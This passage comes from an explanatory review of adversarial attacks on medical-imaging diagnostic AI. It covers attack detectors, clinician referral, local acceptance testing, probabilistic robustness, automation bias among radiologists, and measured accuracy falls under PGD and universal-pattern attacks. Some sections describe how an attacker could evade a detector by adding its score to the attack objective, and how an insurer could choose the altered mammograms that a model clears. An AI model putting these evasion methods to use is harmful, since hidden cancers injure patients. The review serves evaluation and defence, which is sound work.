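| Random forest | 81.2%, 89.1% | 61.7%, 75.9% | 70.9%, 97.9% |

Smaller changes were harder to detect, and detection worsened further below 0.004. Training a detector on fainter attacks helped until the differences were too small for it to learn. Joel and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that very faint attacks also do less damage. The MRI results are less reassuring, because at 0.004 the attack had already ruined the diagnoses and the best detector still misjudged 13% of the images.

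Even with the excellent CT result, false alarms would far outnumber real attacks in a hospital, where attacks are rare. If ResNet's 0.8% error rate were the same for clean and attacked images, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, ten of them attacked, would get about 800 false alarms and ten real ones. Staff who find 80 false alarms for every attack may stop investigating.

The more serious objection is that an attacker can attack the detector too. Joel and colleagues' attacks were designed to fool only the diagnostic model. An attacker who knows about the detector can instead search for an image that maximises

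J(x', y) − λ · D(x')

where J is the diagnostic model's loss, D is the detector's score for "altered", and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. PGD can follow the gradient of this combined quantity just as it follows the gradient of J. The two best detectors in the table are neural networks, so they supply the gradient it needs. The published figures therefore describe an attacker who ignores the detector. Joel and colleagues themselves describe an arms race between defences and ways around them, and conclude that detection can't fully protect a model.

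No comparison of similar breadth seems to have followed. The newer evidence, which concerns wholly synthetic images, is discouraging. In Tordjman's study, four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly classified between 57% and 85% of images in the ChatGPT set as real or fake, and between 52% and 89% of the chest X-rays from RoentGen. None of the four was built as a detector, so a specialised program might do better.

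### Referral and the drift of the system

A detector helps the patient only if somebody acts on its warning. The usual plan is to send images that are suspicious, or that the diagnostic model is unsure about, to a clinician who reads them without seeing the software's answer. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to report when a model has rejected an image and why, and to include the model's confidence where regulation allows.

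Referral lets an evaluator calculate a drift for the system. Let q be the share of attacked images that the software refers, h the clinician's sensitivity on those images, and s the model's sensitivity on the attacked images that remain. Then

system sensitivity under attack = q · h + (1 − q) · s

Suppose an attack lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, and the clinician detects 85% of diseased cases. If the software refers a share q = 90% of attacked images to the clinician, the system detects 82.5% of attacked cases. If it also refers hardly any clean images, the system's drift is 7.5 points instead of 30, so it passes a ten-point limit that the model alone would fail. If the attacker learns to evade the detector and q falls to 10%, the system's sensitivity drops to 62.5%, a drift of 27.5 points. Almost all of the improvement depends on q, which an informed attacker would try to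 reduce.

Referring cases with uncertain scores adds little protection by itself. In the earlier linear example, an attack moved a diseased case's score from 0.88 to 0.13, which looks like a confident all-clear. A rule that refers cases scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 would miss this one.

### Testing in the hospital that will use the model

The last control is local acceptance testing, in which a hospital tries a product on its own patients before relying on it. The American College of Radiology asks each practice to agree in advance on its own figures for acceptable performance, adjusted for its patient groups and types of examination, and to keep monitoring the product afterwards.

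In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets out the procedure in more detail. The hospital first runs the software in "shadow mode", in which it processes real scans but clinicians don't see the results. Staff compare its answers with current practice and estimate how often it raises false alarms. They also test it on a local collection with extra positive cases, such as old chest X-rays of patients who turned out to have lung cancer. They need the extra cases because disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 200, a shadow run of 2,000 scans would include about ten diseased patients, far too few to measure a five-point fall in sensitivity.

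Hospitals in England must keep a hazard log, where staff record how missed disease and false alarms could hurt patients and what they will do about it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants people reading scans to interpret them before looking at the software's answer, so that a wrong answer is less likely to sway them.

These tests are good at detecting when a product performs poorly on images from the local scanner, but they are poor at detecting vulnerability to attack, because a month of ordinary scans almost certainly contains no adversarial examples. A hospital could add some, but it rarely has the model weights needed for white-box attacks, so the manufacturer would still have to run those to measure the worst case.

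### Counting plausible changes instead of the worst one

Supporters of the system view also want to change what a robustness test of the model measures. Probabilistic robustness is the share of plausible random changes to an image that leave the diagnosis correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it in a form equivalent to

R(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

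Here f is the model, x is the image, y is the correct label, and δ is a change no larger than γ. The evaluator has to state the distribution of δ, such as the range of blur a microscope produces.

To estimate probabilistic robustness, software makes many randomly changed copies of each image and counts how many the model classifies correctly. If the model classifies 970 of 1,000 blurred copies of a slide correctly, the estimate for that slide is 0.97. A worst-case test scores the same slide zero because at least one permitted change causes an error. Randomized smoothing also uses random copies, but to prove a result that covers every small change. Probabilistic robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any untested change, and even 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the random changes cause errors.

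Zhang and colleagues published their study in July 2026. They tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, against six kinds of image change. The images came from PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes from the MedMNIST v2 collection, with 7,180 kept for testing. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images. The table gives probabilistic robustness for four of the six kinds of change, with separate figures for each direction of brightness change.

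| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were both relatively robust to pixelation and changes in the tissue stain. Even without an attacker, motion blur lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 50 points compared with clean images. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust, so robustness has to be tested separately.

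The results support the claim that ordinary changes can do great damage, but they don't show how much clinics should expect. MedMNIST v2's images are 28 pixels wide, so a blur of a few pixels wipes out much of the tissue's structure. Zhang and colleagues don't report how strong each change was or how often real slides look like that. They also call probabilistic robustness more practical than worst-case robustness without running an adversarial attack for comparison. The choice of distribution matters as much here as ε does in an attack, because a manufacturer who samples only mild blur will get a high score.

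### Test lists based on clinical practice

Agreeing on the changes beforehand can limit that freedom. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose this for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, about 31% came with no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, offered for 33%, was consistent performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because usually nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only about 10% had been tested on data from outside institutions and 6% on deliberately shifted data.

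Xian and colleagues propose writing a "robustness specification" for each task that lists the situations that matter most. Their example for software that drafts MRI reports has ten entries. The software must handle scanners from the four largest vendors, different contrasts and resolutions, cropped images and common artifacts, and it may refuse an image of very low quality. Each entry becomes a few measurable tests.

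They object to ordinary adversarial tests because a search within a fixed distance of the original may not produce images that a clinic would ever see. They accept that the two approaches overlap and can coexist. The proposal is sensible for accidents, and more useful to a hospital than an accuracy figure at ε = 2/255. However, it is a commentary without an experiment, and the MRI list has no pass marks. The list also leaves out deliberate pixel attacks, so a model could satisfy all ten entries and still fail completely against PGD.

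### Why random tests miss attacks

In the earlier linear example, the classifier misses the diseased case at a threshold of 0.5 only if its sum falls more than 100 times as far as random noise typically moves it. An evaluator could sample random changes for a lifetime without finding one that causes a miss. Probabilistic robustness would therefore round to 100% at any practical precision, even though the attack would succeed every time.

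The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* cites experiments in which adversarial examples were a much better test of robustness than random noise. It also describes a universal attack, which uses a single pattern on many images and had a success rate above 80% against pneumonia models. An intruder with access to the software that passes images to the model could add that pattern to every scan instead of computing a new one for each patient.

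A system-wide limit also makes it hard to say who has to meet it. A manufacturer may sell one model to 500 hospitals, including some that digitally sign their images and some where staff share passwords. FDA already asks manufacturers to plan for the least secure network they expect, where the model may be the only defence. A hospital also can't calculate its own system's drift unless the manufacturer discloses the model's drift. Security controls help against attacks that no model can resist, such as a substituted scan, but the model still needs to be measured by itself.

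### Confirmed attacks

No named hospital, manufacturer or regulator appears to have confirmed an adversarial attack on a diagnostic AI device in clinical use. In 2019, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called such attacks "somewhat theoretical at present". In 2026, Behrends reported on speakers who described a real ransomware attack on a health service, but their examples of manipulated medical AI came from researchers' demonstrations. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published the same year, opens with a case it describes as hypothetical, in which a radiology model misses cancers after an insider tampers with its training images.

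One web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), describes a "confirmed" attack on 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England. The page names no author, trust, vendor or official, and no other outlet seems to have reported the incident, so the page isn't evidence that the attack took place.

The lack of confirmed adversarial attacks is a reason to spend on network security and image quality first, since failures there are well documented. It is weaker evidence that nobody has tried an attack, because a successful one leaves a normal-looking scan and a wrong answer. A hospital without digital signatures or an untouched copy of the file would probably record the error as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

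## What a fall of a few points does to patients

Under some assumptions about the attacker, a hospital that can't tell a successful attack from an ordinary misdiagnosis can reasonably give the two the same weight, as advocates of clinical error tolerances do. This reasoning fails badly under other assumptions. An invented screening programme illustrates the difference.

Suppose a model reads the mammograms of 100,000 women and nobody checks its answers. Of these women, 600 (0.6%) have breast cancer. On clean images the model's sensitivity is 85%, so it detects 510 cancers and misses 90. Its specificity is 90%, so it flags 9,940 healthy women for further tests.

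### Attacks on every image

If someone attacks every image and sensitivity falls by 3 points, the model misses 18 more cancers (600 × 0.03). If specificity falls by 3 points too, 2,982 more healthy women get a false alarm (99,400 × 0.03).

The number of cancers detected in breast screening already swings by 18 between rounds. With 600 cancers and a true sensitivity of 85%, chance alone would move the number detected by up to 17 in either direction in about 19 rounds out of 20. A programme manager who looked only at the totals could easily mistake the attack's effect for chance. This calculation supports the view that clinical error tolerances should set the limit, because clinicians know how to judge a loss of this size.

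The loss is still serious for the 18 women. Some of their tumours would be diagnosed as interval cancers before the next screening round. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening, according to Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026), reporting on a review led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. That comparison doesn't fully apply to an attack, because some interval cancers grow so fast that the previous mammogram showed nothing, whereas an attack hides tumours that the model would have found.

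Each false alarm does less harm than a missed cancer, but there are far more of them. About one in 20 of the women the model recalls has cancer when the images are clean, compared with one in 27 under this attack. For someone who would recall a woman at a 2% risk of cancer, net-benefit weighting counts 2,982 false alarms as equal to 61 missed cancers. Equal falls in sensitivity and specificity therefore do unequal harm, because in this population one point of sensitivity affects six women and one point of specificity affects 994.

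Accuracy barely reflects errors in the smaller group. If an attack hid all 510 cancers the model detects and left the healthy images unchanged, accuracy would fall from 89.97% to 89.46%, or 0.51 points. A rule that allowed a one-point fall in accuracy would therefore pass a model that finds no cancer. This strengthens the case for separate limits, especially on the security view, since someone who wants to hide disease has no reason to alter the healthy images.

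### Attacks on one image in a thousand

Few attackers could reach every image. If someone alters one image in 1,000, picked at random, the expected number of extra missed cancers drops from 18 to 0.018 per round of 100,000 women, or about one every 55 rounds. Even if the attack hid every cancer that the model would otherwise detect in the altered images, it would add about half a missed cancer per round to the 90 that the model misses anyway.

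This result helps the case for a system-wide limit, whose supporters would fix blurred images first. But it does not work as a way to set a drift limit because, like the net-benefit average, it allows almost any drift when attacks are rare.

A fairer calculation includes only the women whose images the attacker alters. If one of these women has cancer, the chance of a miss rises from 15% to 18%, as if her local clinic used a slightly worse test. An evaluator can reasonably give these extra misses the same weight as ordinary errors, provided the attacker picks patients at random and tries only once.

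### Attackers who choose their cases

The attack can hide 18 of the 510 cancers that the model detects on clean images, or about 3.5%. The number actually hidden depends on how the attacker chooses targets.

| How the attacker picks images | Images altered | Expected extra missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 women | 100 | 0.018 |
| At random from the 510 detected cancers | 100 | 3.5 |
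| Only the cancers on which the attack works | 18 | 18 |

The model and its drift are the same in every row, but the harm varies a thousandfold. A dishonest insurer with the images and a copy of the software could cause the harm in the last row by testing each altered image privately and submitting only those that the model clears. The insurer would need to alter 18 images in every 100,000, and the average drift of three points does not measure the risk to the women whose images are altered.

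Repetition has a similar effect. An attacker who can't test his images in advance, and who tries 20 independent cases with a 3.5% chance each, has about a 51% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 18/510)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

The assumption of independence roughly fits attempts on 20 different women, so it suits an extortionist or fraudster who doesn't care which of them the model clears. It doesn't fit 20 runs of the same attack on one mammogram, because the attack either works on that image or it doesn't. Someone who wants to harm one particular woman would need a stronger attack or a new image of her. A dermatologist can easily photograph the same mole many times, but repeating a mammogram 20 times would raise questions.

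These calculations support the view that the threat and the possible harm should set the limit, but they also show how strict that limit could be. For the chance of at least one success in 20 tries to stay below 5%, the attack could hide no more than 0.26% of detected cancers, a drift of about 0.2 points. Advocates of proof would add that a better attack might hide more than 18 cancers.

### Whether readers notice an altered image

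So far we have assumed that the model's answer goes straight to the patient. In most hospitals a clinician also looks at the image and can stop the error, either by noticing the tampering or by making the right diagnosis despite the model's wrong answer. Which of these is possible depends on how the attacker changed the image.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) changed mammograms by far more than a few grey levels. They trained two image-generating networks, one to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and the other to remove it from diseased ones. The original mammograms came from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer.

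The diagnostic model classified 363 of the real test images correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of these (69.1%). The attack was more effective at removing signs of cancer than at adding them. The model missed 42 of the 44 cancers it had detected (95.5%) and raised false alarms on 209 of the 319 healthy images it had classified correctly (65.5%). At the 95.5% rate, the attack would hide about 487 of the 510 detections in the screening example. However, the model was weak and had found only 44 of the 74 cancers in the unaltered images.

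In Zhou and colleagues' study, the AUC measured against the women's real diagnoses would fall from 0.82 on the real mammograms to 0.06 on the altered ones. They report 0.94 for the altered images because they calculated it with the labels reversed, so that a mammogram with its cancer removed counted as healthy.

Five breast imaging specialists then tried to identify the altered images. They first studied 200 real mammograms at the experiment's reduced resolution, then labelled 436 images, about half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. For training, they viewed 100 pairs of original and altered images side by side, with a picture of the difference, and then labelled 440 new images. Each cell of the table shows the figure before training, followed by the figure after it.

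| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted | Real images recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The range of 29% to 71% in Zhou and colleagues' summary overstates how well some of these readers did. The least experienced one spotted 44% of the altered images but also rejected nearly 40% of the real ones, so she was close to guessing. After the training, the reader with 13 years' experience spotted more alterations but mistook about half of the genuine mammograms for fakes. Zhou and colleagues think that clinics could tolerate some extra false alarms of this kind, but a screening programme could not function with that many.

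The images with cancer removed matter most for missed disease. Before the training, the readers spotted between 24% and 68% of these, though each figure is based on only 38 images. A radiologist who fails to spot the alteration has little chance of correcting the model, because the image no longer shows the tumour. She would need another view, an earlier mammogram or the patient's account of a lump. Radiologists in a clinic might do better than the readers in the experiment, who had none of these, but they might also do worse, because the readers knew that some images could be fake.

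Tordjman's March 2026 study offers some evidence about readers without that warning, although it concerns replaced scans instead of altered ones. The radiologists rated the technical quality of the images before they were asked whether anything seemed unusual. Seven of the 17 had noticed the fakes, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Because this is a share of radiologists and not of images, it can't be used as the chance of catching any one fake.

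*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that once radiologists knew some images were fake, they individually classified between 58% and 92% of the ChatGPT set correctly as real or fake. On the chest X-rays from the specialised generator, the range was 62% to 78%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether readers can still see the disease

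An attacker who makes fainter changes leaves the tumour where it is. A clinician can then get the diagnosis right without suspecting anything.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to testing this. The attack passes real chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-prompted image generator, and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the generated X-ray misleads the diagnostic model. It never edits the pixels directly, and the resulting images look less noisy than those produced by PGD.

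For partial lung collapse, the attack lowered the AUC of three standard networks from 0.79 to 0.39, from 0.76 to 0.56 and from 0.68 to 0.40. When the networks had to recognise 15 diseases, their AUCs fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the single-disease test and 73.8% in the 15-disease test.

The 95.9% is encouraging for supporters of the system view, but it is a best case. The assessment appears to rest on one clinician, who didn't see the model's wrong answer. The 73.8% is harder to interpret. The generator may have changed the visible signs of disease in a quarter of the images, in which case the model was not entirely wrong to change its answer. Or the clinician might have changed some readings on a second look even if the X-ray were unaltered, as radiologists often do. Pal and colleagues call for several radiologists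 and a measure of agreement between them, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Radiologists beside a wrong answer

Clinicians often see the model's answer next to the image. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Several experiments have measured how it affects radiologists when the machine is wrong. None used adversarial images, but they are relevant because a clinician who sees a false all-clear doesn't know whether an attacker caused it.

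The most realistic study is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked wrongly.

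On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with the software, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured readers who would otherwise have kept looking. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), fits this explanation. Radiologists using AI detected breast cancer more accurately overall, but they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. An attack that removes the mark from a tumour would leave the tumour in the area that radiologists look at less.

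The fall of 32 points is probably not an exact guide to attacks. The software missed these 14 cancers without being attacked, so they may have been unusually faint, and unaided readers overlooked 29% of them. An attacker hides cancers that the software would have found, some of which would be obvious to a radiologist. On the other hand, 40 of the 60 test cases were cancers. In a real programme, closer to one in 170 cases is a cancer, so readers have less reason to doubt an unmarked image. Everyone used the software in the second round, so the order of the rounds may also have contributed to the fall. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers describe the study as a pilot and published their full results in *Radiology* in July 2026.

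In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found larger effects with simulated software. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The supposed AI suggested the right grade for the first ten, which built trust, and a wrong grade for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
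|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist can choose the wrong grade and still recall the patient, so these falls of 37 to 60 points don't measure missed cancers. The comparison also lacks a condition without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping, as well as from wrong ones doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice, partly because nobody used a real product.

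Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include a condition without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. After the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists made-up results that supposedly came from AI programs. These results labelled four of the cancer cases as normal and eight of the healthy cases as abnormal. One radiologist realized the results were made up, so the analysis covers the other five.

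Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the four mislabelled cancers. With the false all-clear, they missed 33.0% if they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% if they believed it would be deleted, although that difference could be due to chance. They missed 20.7% when the program also drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved mental effort, which left more attention for films without one. Practice may also have helped, because the session with boxes always came last. Each session had only 20 readings of these cancers, four films read by five radiologists, and the confidence interval for the 33.0% was 21.5% to 46.9%.

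They also cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI. When that software missed a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of the readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group without it. In the two mammography experiments that compare readers with and without software, which used technology about twenty years apart, readers given a false all-clear caught roughly half as many cancers as readers without the software.

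The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists requested needless scans for 51.4% of the eight healthy films without AI and for 80.5% to 86.0% when the program labelled them abnormal. In Taib and colleagues' study, specificity on the wrongly marked cases instead rose from 21% to 39% with AI. One healthy mammogram in that study had three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers recalled it without AI and two with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

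Experience may explain part of the disagreement. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging brain arteries on 20 scans. When the AI marked a harmless variant as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of readings unremarkable, down from 63.3%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should concentrate on avoiding false all-clears, because readers can dismiss false marks. That seems right for an experienced team, and it would justify a stricter drift limit for sensitivity than for specificity. A hospital staffed by trainees at night has less reason to rely on its readers to dismiss false marks.

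Some evidence suggests that clinicians can correct an AI's errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines programmes in which two readers assess each mammogram in turn. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was an AI rather than a human. Second readers apparently felt freer to overrule an AI. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found, and overall accuracy was lower with an AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%).

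*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counts 86 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of them. This shows good judgement when they disagreed, but the count leaves out cases in which most of them accepted the software's error. The same study found that readers agreed with each other more when they used the AI. That helps when the AI is right, but when it's wrong, a second opinion from a colleague who saw the same output gives less protection.

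Software that is usually right can help radiologists on average and still mislead them when it is wrong, and an attacker makes it wrong more often. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the Taib study with one published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He thinks the human reader explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues' headline figure covers only cases in which the software was wrong.

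All this evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, found no comparable experiment in which people performing ultrasound scans received deliberately wrong advice. It also cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect suggestions even after hearing that the system was unreliable, so a warning label may not be enough.

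### Adding the clinician to the calculation

The catch rate, c, is the share of cancers that the clinician finds when the model gives a false all-clear. Let a be the share that she acts on when the model flags them correctly. Each cancer that an attack hides moves from the second situation to the first, so in the screening example

extra missed cancers = 18 × (a − c)

If she acts on every correct flag, a is 1 and the 18 fall to 18 × (1 − c). The table applies catch rates from the experiments to the same three-point drift.

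| Source of the catch rate | c | Extra missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician | 0% | 18.0 |
| Taib and colleagues, readers with the AI | 39% | 11.0 |
| Taib and colleagues, same readers without it | 71% | 5.2 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, AI result kept on file | 67.0% | 5.9 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, no AI | 97.3% | 0.5 |

As supporters of a system-wide limit argue, a clinician prevents much of the harm, at least when the tumour is still visible. But estimating this protection from the clinician's unaided performance would overstate it, because seeing the AI's answer doubles the number of extra missed cancers in the Taib figures and multiplies it by about twelve in the Bernstein figures.

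The choice of c also changes the limit for the model. If the whole system may lose three points of sensitivity, the model may lose 3/(1 − 0.39), or 4.9 points, with the lower Taib catch rate and 10.3 points with the higher one. A manufacturer could therefore double its allowance by assuming that radiologists are attentive. A catch rate in the middle of this range would not make up for the complete failure of a model. If an attack hid all 510 detections, a clinician who caught 39% would still leave 311 more women with missed cancers.

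If an attacker targets 20 different women, a clinician catch rate of 39% lowers the chance of at least one success from 51% to 35%, and a rate of 71% lowers it to 19%. These catches don't necessarily expose the attacker, because a radiologist who sees a tumour that the software missed will usually recall the patient and assume that the software made an ordinary mistake. Only someone who recognises that the image was altered has a reason to look for an attacker, and the readers in Zhou and colleagues' study did not reliably recognise altered images.

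The catch rate also depends on how the hospital uses the AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three arrangements. If the AI replaces one of two independent readers, and the remaining radiologist doesn't see its answer, c is her unaided sensitivity. If it assists her as she reads, the lower figures apply. If it sorts the mammograms by expected risk, the attack moves a hidden cancer into a group expected to contain very few. The paper raises the possibility that readers unconsciously shift their standards when a group contains more cancer than usual. The shift would presumably go the other way in a low-risk group. If the hospital leaves that group unread, the catch rate is zero.

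Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists follow an AI more readily when they believe it is more accurate. If so, the catch rate falls as the model improves on clean images, so a hospital can't reuse a rate measured with an older product. Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate under an actual attack, with doctors diagnosing adversarial images while they see the model's wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues asked doctors whether the images were real, Pal and colleagues withheld the model's output, and the automation-bias experiments used ordinary scans.

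Pesapane and the Royal College of Radiologists both advise radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. If this restored the unaided catch rate in the Taib study, it would cut the extra missed cancers from 11 to about five, but radiologists would lose some of the time that the software is supposed to save. Taib and colleagues didn't test this order. Reading the scan first would help against faint pixel changes, which leave the tumour in view, but not against an attacker who has removed the tumour from the image.

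## Whether a small drift can be reached, afforded and believed

The three-point drift in the screening example was an assumption. Researchers who attack diagnostic models without special protection usually measure falls of 25 to 90 points. A manufacturer facing a limit of a few points can train the model to resist attacks, but that tends to make it worse on ordinary images. The manufacturer can also test the model with a weak attack, which may produce the same small figure without changing the model.

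### A chest X-ray model under a one-step attack

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, audited a model that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs, with Nigerian health centres that have few radiologists in mind. They trained DenseNet121, a widely used network, on 600 X-rays and tested it on 150 others, 50 from each class. Their white-box attack took a single gradient step, at 14 perturbation sizes up to 0.3.

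At the smallest budget, 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%, a drift of 27.3 points. Gabriel and Yusuf equate this budget with 2.1% of the brightness range, or about five grey levels out of 255. However, they rescaled the images before giving them to the network. If the attack software applied the budget to the rescaled values, the real change was about one grey level.

| True class (50 films each) | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Fall |
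|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 | 36 | 28 points |
| Other pneumonia | 45 | 35 | 20 points |
| Healthy | 39 | 21 | 36 points |

How bad this is depends on what the clinic wants to know. Of the 14 COVID-19 films the model got wrong, it labelled 13 as other pneumonia. A clinic that only wanted to separate diseased lungs from healthy ones would still have flagged 49 of the 50 COVID-19 patients, a drift of two points for that group. But it would have sent 29 of the 50 healthy people for treatment or more tests, compared with 11 before the attack.

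### Skin lesions and tissue slides under stronger attacks

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared five networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained the networks on 2,637 images and tested them on 660, with a budget of 4/255. The networks were between 85% and 90% accurate on clean images.

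A one-step attack left the five networks with 48% to 65% accuracy, similar to the chest X-ray model's. PGD with 20 steps and the same budget left four of them with less than 1%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, kept 15.2%. The strongest test combined APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. It reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy to 12.7% and every other network's to 0.3% or less.

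Foundation models have much higher accuracy on clean images but are no safer. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses one fixed noise pattern, which can be added to any image. The researchers built the pattern using UNI2-h, a model that turns a small picture of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, that a simple classifier takes as input. They adjusted the pattern until the features of the altered pictures were as different as possible from those of the originals. This took 900 pictures and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

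The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine types of bowel tissue from about 97% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also worked on six models that the researchers hadn't used to build it, so an attacker without access to the target can do great damage here too. On a separate collection covering six tumour types, accuracy fell by about 20%. When Wang and colleagues built a separate pattern for each picture, the model got every picture wrong.

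They allowed changes of up to 20 grey levels, far more than the other studies did, but describe the altered pictures as almost indistinguishable from the originals. The size of the change doesn't explain the damage by itself, because random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models. Gabriel and Yusuf point out that JPEG compression and scanner calibration change pixels by about as much as their own attack did, and suggest that models may already be failing in routine use for that reason. The noise result is evidence against this, because ordinary artefacts of that size, like random noise, rarely line up with the gradient.

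The table sets these falls side by side. None of the models had any protection.

| Model and images | Attack | ε | Clean | Attacked | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, chest X-ray | One step | 0.021 | 89.3% | 62.0% | 27 points |
| DenseNet121, skin | APGD and Square | 4/255 | 89.6% | 0.3% | 89 points |
| ConvNeXt, skin | APGD and Square | 4/255 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 75 points |
| UNI2-h, tissue | Fixed pattern | 20/255 | 97.4% | 12.3% | 85 points |
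| Virchow2, tissue | Same pattern, no access to the model | 20/255 | 97.2% | 25.5% | 72 points |
| Prov-GigaPath, tissue | Same pattern, no access to the model | 20/255 | 96.4% | 48.7% | 48 points |

The smallest fall is more than five times a five-point limit. Models that compare images with text do no better. According to *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025), ten-step PGD with a budget of only 1/255 brought the average accuracy of BioMedCLIP, a medical model of this type, close to zero on six medical datasets.

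*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost 0.05 of AUC on average when researchers tested them on data from another. A five-point limit on AUC loss would therefore let an attack do about as much harm as a typical change of scanner or protocol. Ordinary changes can harm some models far more, though. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), a benchmark of 40 kinds of image degradation, medical models' scores for answering questions about images dropped by less than 20%, while those of the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 54%.

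### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training is the best-established way to reduce these falls. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training chooses them to give the lowest loss on the worst version of each image that an attack can find within the budget:

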